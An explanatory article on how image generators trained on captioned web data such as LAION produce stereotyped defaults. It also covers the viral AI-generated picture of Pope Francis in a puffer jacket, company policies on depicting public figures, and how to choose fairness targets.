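# Bias and stereotyping in image generators trained on captioned web data

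## How image generators learn to draw people from captioned web pictures

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, FLUX and the picture tools in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's models alone produce more than 3 billion images a week, according to *OpenAI launches Images 2.5 with faster editing tools* (Mitchell, 2026).

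A prompt rarely describes a person completely, but a picture of one has to show an apparent age, a skin tone, clothes and a setting. The generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out by following regularities in its training data. For open models such as Stable Diffusion, that data consists of billions of web pictures and their accompanying text. The results often follow stereotypes of gender, race and class.

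### From a web page to a training pair

The training data of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, includes a picture of a woman in a car repair shop. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reproduces the picture's caption, which describes a "smiling young female mechanic inspecting a CV joint on a car". The picture and caption reached the training data together through the code of a web page, where an image tag gives the address of the picture file and often a line of alternative text, or alt-text. Browsers can show this text when the picture fails to load, screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it for indexing.

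LAION, a German non-profit, collected pairs of pictures and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied since 2008. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *LAION-5B*. They searched the archive for image tags with alt-text, sorted the texts by language and downloaded the pictures. They threw out texts shorter than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. That left about 50 billion pairs, many of them useless because the text had nothing to do with the picture.

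To find the useful ones, LAION relied on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, $z_i$, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, $z_t$. OpenAI trained them so that the lists for a matching picture and text point in nearly the same direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

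$$\text{score} = \frac{z_i \cdot z_t}{\lVert z_i \rVert \, \lVert z_t \rVert}$$

For its first large collection, LAION dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold that Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues chose by looking at examples (*LAION-400M*, 2021). For LAION-5B, the cut-off was 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else. This removed around 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion, 2.32 billion of them with English captions. *LAION-5B* also describes a smaller "aesthetic" subset, selected by a simple estimator built on CLIP that rates how attractive an image is. Stable Diffusion's developers trained on that subset as well.

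A high CLIP score means that a picture and its text match, but it doesn't measure what the text leaves out or whether the collection as a whole shows a fair range of people. OpenAI trained CLIP itself on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), it gathered them by looking for texts that matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. Any skew in those pairs could have entered LAION through the filter, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect them because the company never released them.

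The LAION-5B team warned against using the dataset in deployed systems without carefully examining the biases of the resulting models. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) mentions that the dataset was later found to contain an estimated 700 million duplicate images and links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION then issued a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs.

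### Captions written for other purposes

People write alt-text to make pages accessible, improve search rankings or sell something, and hardly ever to teach a machine what a picture contains. Google tells site owners to write alt-text that "uses keywords appropriately". Its example of what to avoid is a puppy photo whose alt-text includes labrador, wolfhound, setter, pointer and "cheap dogfood". Schuhmann and colleagues found similar product tags and search keywords in the part of LAION-5B where the software could not detect a language. OpenAI's researchers had the same problem with their own data. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 paper on DALL-E 3 by Betker, Goh and colleagues, shows a photo of a bathtub whose alt-text is an advertisement for a plumbing shop.

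Even an accurate caption describes the whole picture rather than a particular person in it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, ran detection software over the smaller LAION collection and found nearly 200 million usable outlines of people in about 108 million images. Most of these images show one person, but some show as many as 55, and each image has only one caption. If a photo of a surgeon with a patient is captioned "surgeon at work", nothing in the image-caption pair marks which person is the surgeon.

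Captions also leave out what the writer takes for granted. Betker and colleagues note that they tend to name the main subject and skip the background, the number and position of objects, and common-sense details such as colour. With people, what counts as common sense depends on who is writing. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, German and Dutch descriptions of the same 1,014 photos. Writers in all three languages often used words like "black" or "Asian" for people who were not white. In Dutch and German, they called someone white only to contrast that person with somebody of another ethnicity in the same picture, and the English descriptions had just five exceptions to this pattern. The paper also recounts an earlier comparison in which English-speaking annotators called a woman "Asian" while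 Chinese annotators called her "middle-aged". These were paid workers describing photos on request, so the numbers do not apply directly to alt-text, though people who write alt-text probably have the same habit.

Seshadri and colleagues found an explicit gender word in 68% of the captions for female mechanics in their LAION sample, but in only 30% of those for male mechanics. A picture of a woman captioned "female mechanic" contributes to what a model draws for that phrase, and much less to what it draws for "mechanic".

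### Learning by removing noise

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models. Training one means spoiling pictures with random noise and having a neural network work out what the noise was. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the spoiling step as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

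Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number that falls as the step $t$ rises, from near 1, where the picture is almost intact, to near 0, where almost nothing of it remains. The training software picks a random step, mixes the picture with the corresponding amount of noise, and gives the network the noisy picture $x_t$, the step $t$ and the caption $c$. The network outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. The software measures the squared difference between this estimate and the actual noise, adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next captioned picture.

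A text encoder converts the caption into vectors, or lists of numbers, which the network takes as input at every step. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, and some other models use one from Google's language model T5. When the picture is mostly noise, the caption is the best available clue to the image underneath.

To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise. It has the network estimate the noise using the user's prompt in place of the caption, removes part of it, and repeats until a picture remains. Ordinarily, this does not reproduce a stored photo. The repair-shop picture has left only a tiny adjustment to the network, mixed with the adjustments from billions of other pairs.

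Averaging explains much about image generators' defaults. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the noise patterns that could have led to this noisy picture with this caption, weighted by their probability. If nine in ten training pictures with a certain kind of caption show men, the average leans toward men. Small differences in the starting noise still lead some runs to produce women, and each run settles on one person as the picture clears up. A perfectly trained network would therefore draw women about as often as they appear in training pictures with similar text. Seshadri and colleagues' figures for engineers fit this pattern, with women in 10% of the training images whose captions gave no gender and 10% of the generated images.

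### Guidance, and why it narrows the results

Hardly anyone uses the bare procedure, because the pictures follow the prompt too loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the software blanks out the caption at random for a share of the pictures, so that a single network learns to estimate noise both with a text and without one. At each step of generation it makes both estimates and combines them:

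$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

In words: take the estimate without a prompt ($\varnothing$ stands for the empty text), work out how the prompt changes it, and apply that change $w$ times over. At $w = 1$ this is ordinary generation with a prompt. Above 1 it overshoots on purpose, which according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) makes pictures fit the prompt better but often reduces their variety and oversaturates the colours. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as $(1+w)$ times the estimate with the prompt minus $w$ times the one without, so their $w$ is one lower for the same effect. Anyone comparing settings between papers should check which version is in use.)

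Guidance reduces variety by making pictures that are typical of the prompt more likely. In the idealised case, the guided model generates a picture $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, where $c$ is the prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. The term $p(c \mid x)$ measures how strongly the picture suggests the prompt, so a larger $w$ shifts probability towards typical pictures and away from the rest. The gender of the person shown can affect how typical a picture is.

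Suppose, in a simplified case, that women are half of the people in the training pictures but a quarter of those captioned "engineer", and that gender is the only feature that matters. At $w = 1$ the model draws one woman for every three men. At $w = 2$ the ratio is one to nine, or 10% women, and at $w = 3$ it is one to 27, or under 4%. Real models shift the ratio less, because many other features make a picture look like an engineer and the sampling only approximates the formula.

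Stronger guidance can shift the gender balance of generated pictures. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated pictures for 25 occupations, with four phrasings each, at low and high guidance. For occupations where men are the majority of US workers, stronger guidance in the model FLUX.2 raised the share of men in 96.2% of the occupation-phrasing pairs, and the average increase in those pairs was 18.2 percentage points. For occupations with a female majority, it raised the share of women in only 39.6% of pairs. In Stable Diffusion 3 the two figures were much closer, at 75.0% for male-majority occupations and 70.8% for female-majority ones. CLIP assigned the gender labels, so these figures include some of its errors.

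The guidance formula plausibly explains the asymmetry. Guidance pushes images away from what the model draws with no prompt, and Kim and colleagues infer that for both models those unprompted pictures lean female. An occupation shown as 55% women would then be less female than the unprompted pictures, so guidance would push it toward men. When they shifted the empty prompt toward "male" to compensate, the asymmetry shrank.

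An auditor cannot measure a single gender ratio for "engineer" in a model, because the ratio depends on the guidance scale. The default scale differs between models (7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3, 4.0 for FLUX.2), and users of open models can change it.

### What "a photo of an engineer" leaves open

The prompt "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify the person's gender, age, skin tone, hair or build, the country, or whether the setting is a building site or an office, but a picture can't leave all of these out. Researchers call such a prompt underspecified. Nearly every prompt is underspecified in some respect, so the term is only meaningful relative to an attribute that the picture must show.

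A short prompt leaves the generator to fill in much more than gender and race. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, researchers described more than 100 pictures that Midjourney had made for prompts such as "journalist" and "fact-checker". For the general job titles, everyone was young. "Journalist", "reporter" and "correspondent" produced only light-skinned people. All the figures stood among city buildings, none had tattoos or piercings, and many of the pictures included typewriters and oversized old cameras. The sample is small and the model is old.

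The noun in a caption or prompt can be ambiguous. Seshadri and colleagues point out that "president" in training captions may mean the head of a company or a basketball club, while Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a president" tend to show a national leader, often an American one. Naming one attribute also does not keep the others neutral. Park, An and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* that the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

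### Language models take over the reading

The systems described so far pass the prompt through a fairly simple encoder, but by 2025 and 2026 this was no longer the norm in new systems. The change began with better captions. Betker and colleagues trained DALL-E 3 with machine-written descriptions, many times longer than alt-text, as 95% of its captions. A model trained this way needs long prompts to perform best, but users type short ones, so they had the language model GPT-4 expand each request into a detailed description first.

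Newer open systems, including Qwen-Image, FLUX.2, SANA1.5 and OmniGen2, build a language model into the generator. Park and colleagues write the process in two steps. The language model turns the user's prompt $u$ into a text representation $e = f(u; s)$, where $s$ is a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The image network then turns $e$ and random noise into a picture. This improves the handling of complicated requests. It also adds a stage at which "an engineer" can acquire a gender before any drawing starts, and in Park and colleagues' tests these systems had more skewed output than four models without a language model. (The two groups differ in training data and size as well, so the comparison can't pin the difference on the language model alone.)

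Some companies generate images inside a multimodal model, which handles both text and pictures, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI's current image models can also write text in the pictures they draw. For a safety test, OpenAI had them answer biology and cybersecurity questions by producing a picture with the working and the answer written in it.

The training data for these models is largely secret. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes it in one short paragraph, which lists public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers, and says that OpenAI filters it. The card doesn't give the size of the data, list specific sources or mention captions. It reports safety results in nine categories, from sexual content to extremism, but none on how the models depict people by default. Outsiders can still measure patterns in the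 images such a product generates, but they can't compare them with its training data, which is why much of the research on causes uses LAION and older versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Bias, stereotype and default

A *default* is what a model tends to draw for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. One picture of a male engineer doesn't show a default, because a default is a tendency across many pictures. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) links defaults in images to similar defaults in language, noting that people who hear generic masculine forms tend to think of men even when told not to, and that scholars of race describe whiteness as a norm that goes unnamed.

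A *stereotype* is a widespread generalisation that ties a group of people to a role, trait or setting, such as women to nursing. Many defaults follow stereotypes, but others, like the typewriters on the journalists' desks, are merely odd.

Kim and colleagues define bias as a group's share of the generated pictures minus its share of a target distribution, the mix that someone has decided the model should produce. If 10% of the generated engineers are women, the bias for women is −40 percentage points when the target is 50% and −10 when the target is 20%. Seshadri and colleagues use a target of 50%. Papers that use different targets can report very different amounts of bias for identical pictures.

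This definition covers only skewed frequencies. A model can also portray a group in a demeaning way, and counting people won't detect that. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives an example from LLaVA, a model that writes about pictures. Given a photo of a Black man running, LLaVA made up a childhood in "a low-income neighborhood with limited opportunities". For a white woman running, it made up two parents in business. The runners differ in gender as well as race, so the pair is more an illustration than a controlled test. Similarly, an image generator could draw Black doctors at exactly the target rate but place all of them in run-down clinics.

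## The Pope in the puffer jacket and other images of real people

In March 2023, a picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer jacket reached millions of Twitter users, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. It is the best-known fake photograph from an image generator, and it showed exactly what its maker had requested. The same article also discusses generators that draw company directors as white men, a skewed default that nobody requested. The two problems have different causes, and fixing one does little to fix the other.

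### How the picture spread

Pablo Xavier, a 31-year-old construction worker from the Chicago area, made the picture on a Friday afternoon with Midjourney. The company had released a new, more photorealistic version of its generator nine days earlier, on 15 March, as Hetzner (2023), in *What is Midjourney?*, reports. Xavier had taken psychedelic mushrooms and wanted to make something funny. TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms* quotes the wording he gave to BuzzFeed News: "The Pope in Balenciaga puffy coat, Moncler, walking the streets of Rome, Paris". (Balenciaga and Moncler are fashion brands. Xavier was speaking from memory, and other reports give the prompt slightly differently.)

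He posted four versions to a Facebook group for AI art and then to a Reddit forum for Midjourney users, where readers knew the images were AI-generated. Leonardo Alpuche, a content creator in Mexico, then tweeted one of the four without that context. He told the art magazine Hyperallergic that he had meant it as a joke (*AI-Generated “Dope Francis” Fools the Internet*). By Saturday 25 March the image had gone viral. The model Chrissy Teigen wrote that she had thought the jacket was real. The science communicator Hank Green polled his followers, and nearly half of the 240,000 who answered had believed it too, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2023). People chose whether to answer, so the poll can't be used to estimate how much of the general public was fooled.

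The picture had visible flaws. Francis's hand was smeared and held an unidentifiable object, the crucifix on his chain was crude, and the lenses of his glasses were warped. These flaws were easy to miss on a phone, and few people had a reason to look for them. Mike Caulfield, a misinformation researcher quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, compared the picture with fakes from the same month that showed Donald Trump under arrest. A real arrest would have been widely reported, so anyone could check. Viewers of the Pope picture could only ask themselves whether he might wear such a coat, which seemed possible.

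Xavier regretted the picture once he saw people citing it as evidence of the Catholic Church's lavish spending. In January 2024, Francis mentioned that he had been the victim of a deepfake himself when he warned of the "perverse" dangers of AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 510*, a public record of the case, classifies it as misinformation, which is right. (It also names Eliot Higgins as the person who used Midjourney. Higgins made the Trump pictures, and the news reports agree that the Pope was Xavier's work.)

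Midjourney put the Pope in a puffer jacket because Xavier's prompt specified one. The harm came from viewers mistaking the image for a photograph.

### What the captions contributed

Midjourney hasn't published its training data, so nobody outside the company can count the pictures that contributed to the fake. Popular Science's *Why an AI image of Pope Francis in a fly jacket* points out that the new version of Midjourney was especially convincing with public figures, who appear many times in such data. The training pictures presumably included many captioned as showing Francis and many captioned as showing puffer jackets. They didn't need to include one of Francis in a puffer jacket, because the network could learn how a padded coat hangs on a body from pictures of other people.

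*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many pictures of a person Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public, needs to imitate that person's face. The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians with very different numbers of pictures in LAION. They searched the captions for each name and used face recognition to check who was in the picture. They also ran a parallel test on artists' painting styles. Across both tests, on average only 60% of the images whose captions named a person or artist contained that person's face or that artist's style. The researchers then had Stable Diffusion draw each celebrity and politician 1,000 times and measured how closely the generated faces resembled those in the training pictures.

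When they sorted the people by number of training pictures, the resemblance jumped at a threshold. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For version 2.1, it was 369 and 527. As a check, 15 volunteers rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of who was recognisable agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases.

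Verma and colleagues estimated these numbers by comparing different people within a finished model. The direct test would be to train a series of models with increasing numbers of pictures of the same person, which they estimate would cost about $10 million per person. Their method also assumes that every picture of someone is equally useful, which some of their results contradict. Still, a few hundred pictures is a tiny fraction of a collection of billions, and Francis was one of the most photographed people in the world.

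### Finding out where a detail came from

When a picture of a real person contains something surprising, an auditor first needs to know what caused it. The user may have asked for it, a prompt-rewriting layer may have altered the request, the model may have added it by default, or the training data may have lacked good pictures of that person. The following checks distinguish these causes, starting with the easiest.

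1. Look for the detail in the user's own prompt. If it is there, the user supplied it.
2. Read the prompt that the image model received, if the product shows it. A detail that appears there but not in the user's request came from the rewriting layer.
3. Remove the detail from the request and generate the plain version many times. If the detail keeps turning up and no rewritten prompt mentions it, it is a default.
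4. Compare the faces with photographs of the person. If the face is wrong, or changes from one picture to the next, the model has probably not learned what this person looks like.

The jacket came from the prompt, in which Xavier wrote "puffy coat". An auditor who had only the picture could request "a portrait of Pope Francis" 20 times and read any rewritten prompts. If all 20 portraits showed him without a puffer jacket, the jacket would not be a strong default. It could still be a weaker one, because a detail that appears in 14% of a model's pictures will be missing from all of 20 about one time in twenty. With 60 pictures, the same is true of a detail that appears in 5%. If jackets did appear in the plain portraits, and the rewritten prompts didn't mention them, that would be a fault in the model.

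The checks apply to one detail at a time, because the details of a single picture can have different sources. No published version of Xavier's prompt mentions a colour. The model probably made the coat white by default, because popes wear white in nearly every photograph, and the colour happened to make the fake more believable. The smeared hand was a drawing error, common in the generators of early 2023, rather than a request or a default in the sense used here.

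Rewritten prompts can show where the diversity in a set of generated pictures came from. Brookings, a US research institute, published the expanded version of the prompt "a group of rich people", to which the rewrite had added a phrase about a diverse group of individuals. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures made from the short prompt showed some diversity of skin tone. Without the expanded text, an auditor might have credited the image model with that diversity. Reading the expanded prompt would also identify the source when a product changes a historical figure's race or sex without being asked, as Google's Gemini did with popes in 2024.

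Some newer products make the check harder. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, has a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about the request before drawing. A surprising detail could then come from a web page found in that search, so an auditor would need a record of the search as well as the final prompt.

### When the model doesn't know the face

Stable Diffusion's pictures of Cacee Cobb, one of the celebrities in Verma and colleagues' test, don't look like her. LAION contains 706 pictures of her, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them. The others show her with other people, and the captions don't identify which face is hers. Sofia Hellqvist, now a Swedish princess, is alone in only 67 of her 1,296 pictures, and the model draws her poorly too. Verma and colleagues couldn't find one cause for all such cases, but the group photos fit another of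 their results. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, and the model needed fewer pictures to learn a politician's face.

A better-known case is harder to explain. In 2024 Elon Musk shared a picture from Grok, his company xAI's AI system, that was meant to show Vice President Kamala Harris as a communist dictator. Tangermann reports in *For Some Reason, AI Generators Are Absolutely Butchering Attempts to Draw Kamala* that it showed a woman in a red suit who looked almost nothing like Harris. The user chose the dictator theme but not the wrong face. The website Kill the DJ, summarising Wired's reporting on the case, repeats the suggestion that generators had fewer well-labelled pictures of Harris to learn from. The photo agency Getty Images had about 63,000 pictures of her and more than 561,000 of Trump.

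That ratio suggests a shortage of pictures, but 63,000 is over a hundred times as many as Stable Diffusion seems to need. A shortage could explain the failure only if Grok's training data, which is not public, included few of those pictures or few with usable captions. Grok clearly got Harris's likeness wrong, but a lack of training pictures is only a possible cause.

An image generator draws a person even when it hasn't learned the name in the prompt. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with pairs of names such as Jodie Foster, the actor, and "Jolie Fuster", an invented near-copy. The model draws Foster's face for the real name, but for the invented one it makes up a plausible stranger based on the gender and ethnicity the name suggests. If asked for a little-known chemist with a Vietnamese name, it would draw a generic Vietnamese chemist. When a model has little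 data about a person, it falls back on its defaults for people in general, including stereotypes.

Alper and colleagues turned the difference into a test that needs no photograph of the person. They generate $k = 4$ pictures from a name and have face-recognition software convert each face into a list of numbers $e_i$ of length 1. With $\bar{e}$ as the average of the four lists, the dispersion is

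$$\delta = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert e_i - \bar{e} \rVert^2$$

$\delta$ is 0 if the four faces are identical and 0.75 if they have nothing in common. A model that has learned a face should draw it consistently, so a low $\delta$ suggests a real likeness and a high $\delta$ suggests an invented face. A second measure compares a name's average face with the average faces for other names, because invented faces tend to resemble one another.

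The researchers tried this on 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, from the very famous to the obscure. Dispersion alone accounted for 55% of the variation in how closely the pictures resembled the real person in the base version of Stable Diffusion XL, but only 14% to 29% in the three other models. Two of those three are versions of FLUX, which tends to draw similar faces whatever the prompt. A model can draw the same wrong face four times, so anyone auditing pictures of a public figure should also compare them with real photographs.

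People should judge how closely generated faces resemble real ones, or at least check the software's scores. Alper and colleagues paid workers to rate this resemblance and compared their ratings with the scores. The correlation was 0.74 for white public figures, but 0.44 for Black and 0.36 for Asian ones. An audit that relied on the software alone would be least reliable for some of the groups it was probably meant to protect.

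### Why filtering captions doesn't suit requested fakes

The captions that made the jacket picture possible were presumably ordinary and accurate, such as "Pope Francis greets pilgrims" or "men's white down jacket", so filtering out false or stereotyped captions would not have prevented it.

The developer could remove pictures of Francis from the training data. But if a few hundred pictures are enough for a model to learn a face, the filter would have to catch nearly all of his, under every name that captions use for him. Verma and colleagues counted just 172 pictures for the actor Thandiwe Newton, and couldn't understand why Stable Diffusion drew her so well until they searched for "Thandie Newton" and found 12,177 more. A filter that worked would also stop the model from drawing Francis accurately for a history lesson or a cartoon. Users would get an invented old man in white instead.

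FLUX may be an example. It drew the actor Casey Wilson as a generic woman, while Stable Diffusion XL produced a fair likeness. Some users have speculated that FLUX's developers removed names from the captions or replaced the captions altogether, though Alper and colleagues cite only forum posts for this. Many current products also edit photographs that users upload, which doesn't require the person's face to be in the training data.

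Fake images that users request require controls on the prompt, on the finished picture and on what viewers learn about its origin. These controls do not change what the model draws when the prompt is "an engineer".

### Blocking public figures, or letting them opt out

OpenAI has tried two different policies. For DALL·E 3, launched in October 2023, it tried to prevent all pictures of public figures. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes four measures. ChatGPT refused some requests, a blocklist caught certain names, ChatGPT removed names when it rewrote prompts, and a classifier checked the finished pictures for famous faces. OpenAI used the classifier partly because an early version of the model occasionally drew a real celebrity when the prompt named nobody.

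In a test with 500 machine-written requests for public figures, 2.5% of the early version's pictures showed one, and none of the launch version's did. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from its trial users that seemed likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these and the image component refused 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without one.

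Those other pictures show that a policy meant to prevent fakes can introduce distortions nobody requested. In OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT changed "Kim Jong-un" to "a political leader" in a request for a picture of him on a beach in Hawaii, and changed "Nelson Mandela" to "a well-respected elderly black politician" in another. The Mandela version keeps his race and age. The Kim version specifies neither, so the image model fills them in with whatever it usually draws for a political leader. A blog post by the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, reports that DALL-E's guardrails turned the Obamas white in this way. The user had named a particular couple, but the rewriting layer made the prompt less specific and the image model fell back on a default.

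When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, it said it would no longer block pictures just because they showed adult public figures (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). It would still try to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors, along with violent, hateful, erotic and certain other material. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, made the case for this in a blog post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She didn't want the company's employees to decide who is important enough to deserve protection, and an opt-out list leaves the choice to the people concerned. She also argued that companies tend to undervalue small everyday pleasures when they weigh them against imagined disasters, and that nobody sees the good uses a ban prevents. The system card mentions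 education, history, satire and political speech. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* notes that xAI's Grok had almost no restrictions on images at the time.

A general block protects even people who have never heard of the product, while an opt-out protects only those who know about it and act, and most of them first learn of the problem when a fake is already circulating. BGR, a technology site, objected that the new policy made deepfakes too easy. A company can also choose something in between, as Midjourney did when it blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. Its chief executive, David Holz, told users he didn't want to spend all his time policing political speech, as Nover reports for GZERO Media.

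Companies can often recognise a harmful sexual or violent image by looking at it. The Pope's jacket is a harder case, because the picture was harmless among people who knew its origin and misleading once Alpuche tweeted it without that context. Checking prompts and pictures can't reveal how someone will later caption them. Under the rules of March 2025, the jacket would probably have been allowed unless Francis had opted out, whereas DALL·E 3's block was designed to stop it. The block is safer against deception, but the opt-out is better for satire and for accurate pictures of named people. Within weeks of the election of Leo XIV in May 2025, DW's *Fact check* (2025) still found social media full of fakes of popes, including a sermon in which Leo appeared to praise the military ruler of Burkina Faso.

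### Layers of checks

OpenAI's newer image products check the prompt before it reaches the image model. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then checks all text and pictures that go into the generator, and finally the finished image. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test of these checks with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden images. The generator made 685 such images. The check on images would have caught 598 of them, and the check on prompts caught another 60, leaving 27, or 0.9% of all attempts.

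In thinking mode, the checks caught 87.5% of the forbidden images, down from 96.1%. The final result was nearly the same, at 0.8%, because the system turned more requests into harmless ones and produced fewer forbidden images to begin with. The catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a product's safety.

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, covers two models, called Sunburst and Flare. Its results include a row labelled "Other (e.g., religious figures)", which looks like the place to find out about fake popes:

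| Model | Safe image | Unsafe image blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

The row covers much more than its label suggests. According to OpenAI's footnote, it combines religious figures with religious satire, fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and requests that include an image. The card gives no separate figure for any of these. OpenAI also designed the prompts to provoke violations, so 1.64% does not measure how often ordinary users get forbidden images. The differences between the models in the last column are not statistically significant.

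The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Across all categories, Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture in 1.64% of cases in the September test, nearly twice the rate in April. (Sunburst's figure in the table is the same by coincidence.) "Safe" means only that the image didn't break OpenAI's rules, so a picture of the wrong person, or of a stereotyped stand-in for the right one, would count as safe.

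### Marks and labels

Provenance marks record that a picture came from an image generator, so they address the mistake that people made about the Pope. OpenAI uses two kinds. C2PA is an industry standard for storing information about a picture's origin in the image file, where software can read it. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which OpenAI added with Images 2.5 to make the record more resilient. Images 2.0 also had a watermark, which OpenAI combined with internal tools for recognising its own pictures.

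An invisible mark helps viewers only if a website checks for it and displays the result. Twitter eventually labelled Alpuche's tweet as AI-generated, and users attached a note explaining the picture's origin, but by then a great many people had seen it. Marks also do nothing about stereotypes, since a correctly labelled picture of a male engineer still adds to the number of pictures that show engineers as men.

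Some governments now require labels. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated images that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect, and users who make deepfakes to disclose that they are fake. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, though the European Commission later proposed giving companies more time to mark output from generators already on the market. The duty to disclose doesn't cover purely personal, non-professional use. If these rules had applied in the EU in 2023, Midjourney would have had to mark the Pope's picture, but someone like Xavier, who made it for fun, would probably not have had to say that it was fake.

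## Deciding what the model should draw when the prompt does not say

An auditor can measure bias only against a target distribution, and choosing that target is partly a value judgement. For "a photo of a nurse", at least five targets are plausible, and the same set of pictures can match some but not others.

### Five candidate targets

The simplest target gives every group an equal share, so half of the nurses in the pictures would be men. The best argument for this target is that it doesn't carry past discrimination forward. The make-up of an occupation depends partly on whom schools and employers used to turn away, and a generator that copies it keeps showing the result to people who are still choosing a career. Equal shares also work for prompts such as "a successful person", for which there are no official statistics. The target is harder to apply to race, because someone has to choose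 the groups. With four groups (white, Black, Asian and other), each gets 25%. OpenAI sorted GPT-4o's pictures into seven groups, three of them Asian, and equal shares for those groups would make 43% of the pictured nurses Asian.

A target based on the real workforce has the advantage that the pictures, taken together, give viewers an accurate impression. Anyone can also check it against published figures. In the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* puts women at 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025. By race, 70.6% were white, 16.0% Black and 10.6% Asian. Another column gives 10.0% as Hispanic, a category that overlaps with the others. (These are averages of 11 months, as USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?* explains, because of that autumn's federal shutdown.)

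The workforce target can also require large changes to a model. Women are 41.7% of US physicians outside surgery, radiology and emergency medicine, so a model that drew only male doctors would miss the target by a wide margin. The main difficulty is choosing the right row of the table. Licensed practical nurses, who are listed separately from registered nurses, are 28.6% Black, and nursing assistants are 39.3% Black. For a vaguer prompt, such as "a person at work", the natural comparison is all US workers, 47% of whom are women.

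The argument for using figures from the user's own country is that a picture should look plausible where people will see it, and US figures make little sense for a user in Glasgow. Women are 85% of nurses worldwide, according to The Week (2025), which cites a World Health Organization report. But men outnumber women in 15 of the 150 countries that supplied figures, ten of them in the African region, according to Down To Earth's *New WHO report warns of worsening global nursing shortage*. In the UK, women are 87.6% of the professional register and Black, Asian and ethnic minority people are 33.8%, according to the nursing and midwifery regulator (NMC, 2026). The register includes midwives and nursing associates, and some people on it are not currently working. Even one country may be too large a unit, since the ethnic minority share is 36% in NMC's report for England, 15.3% in its report for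 Wales and 9.1% in its report for Scotland.

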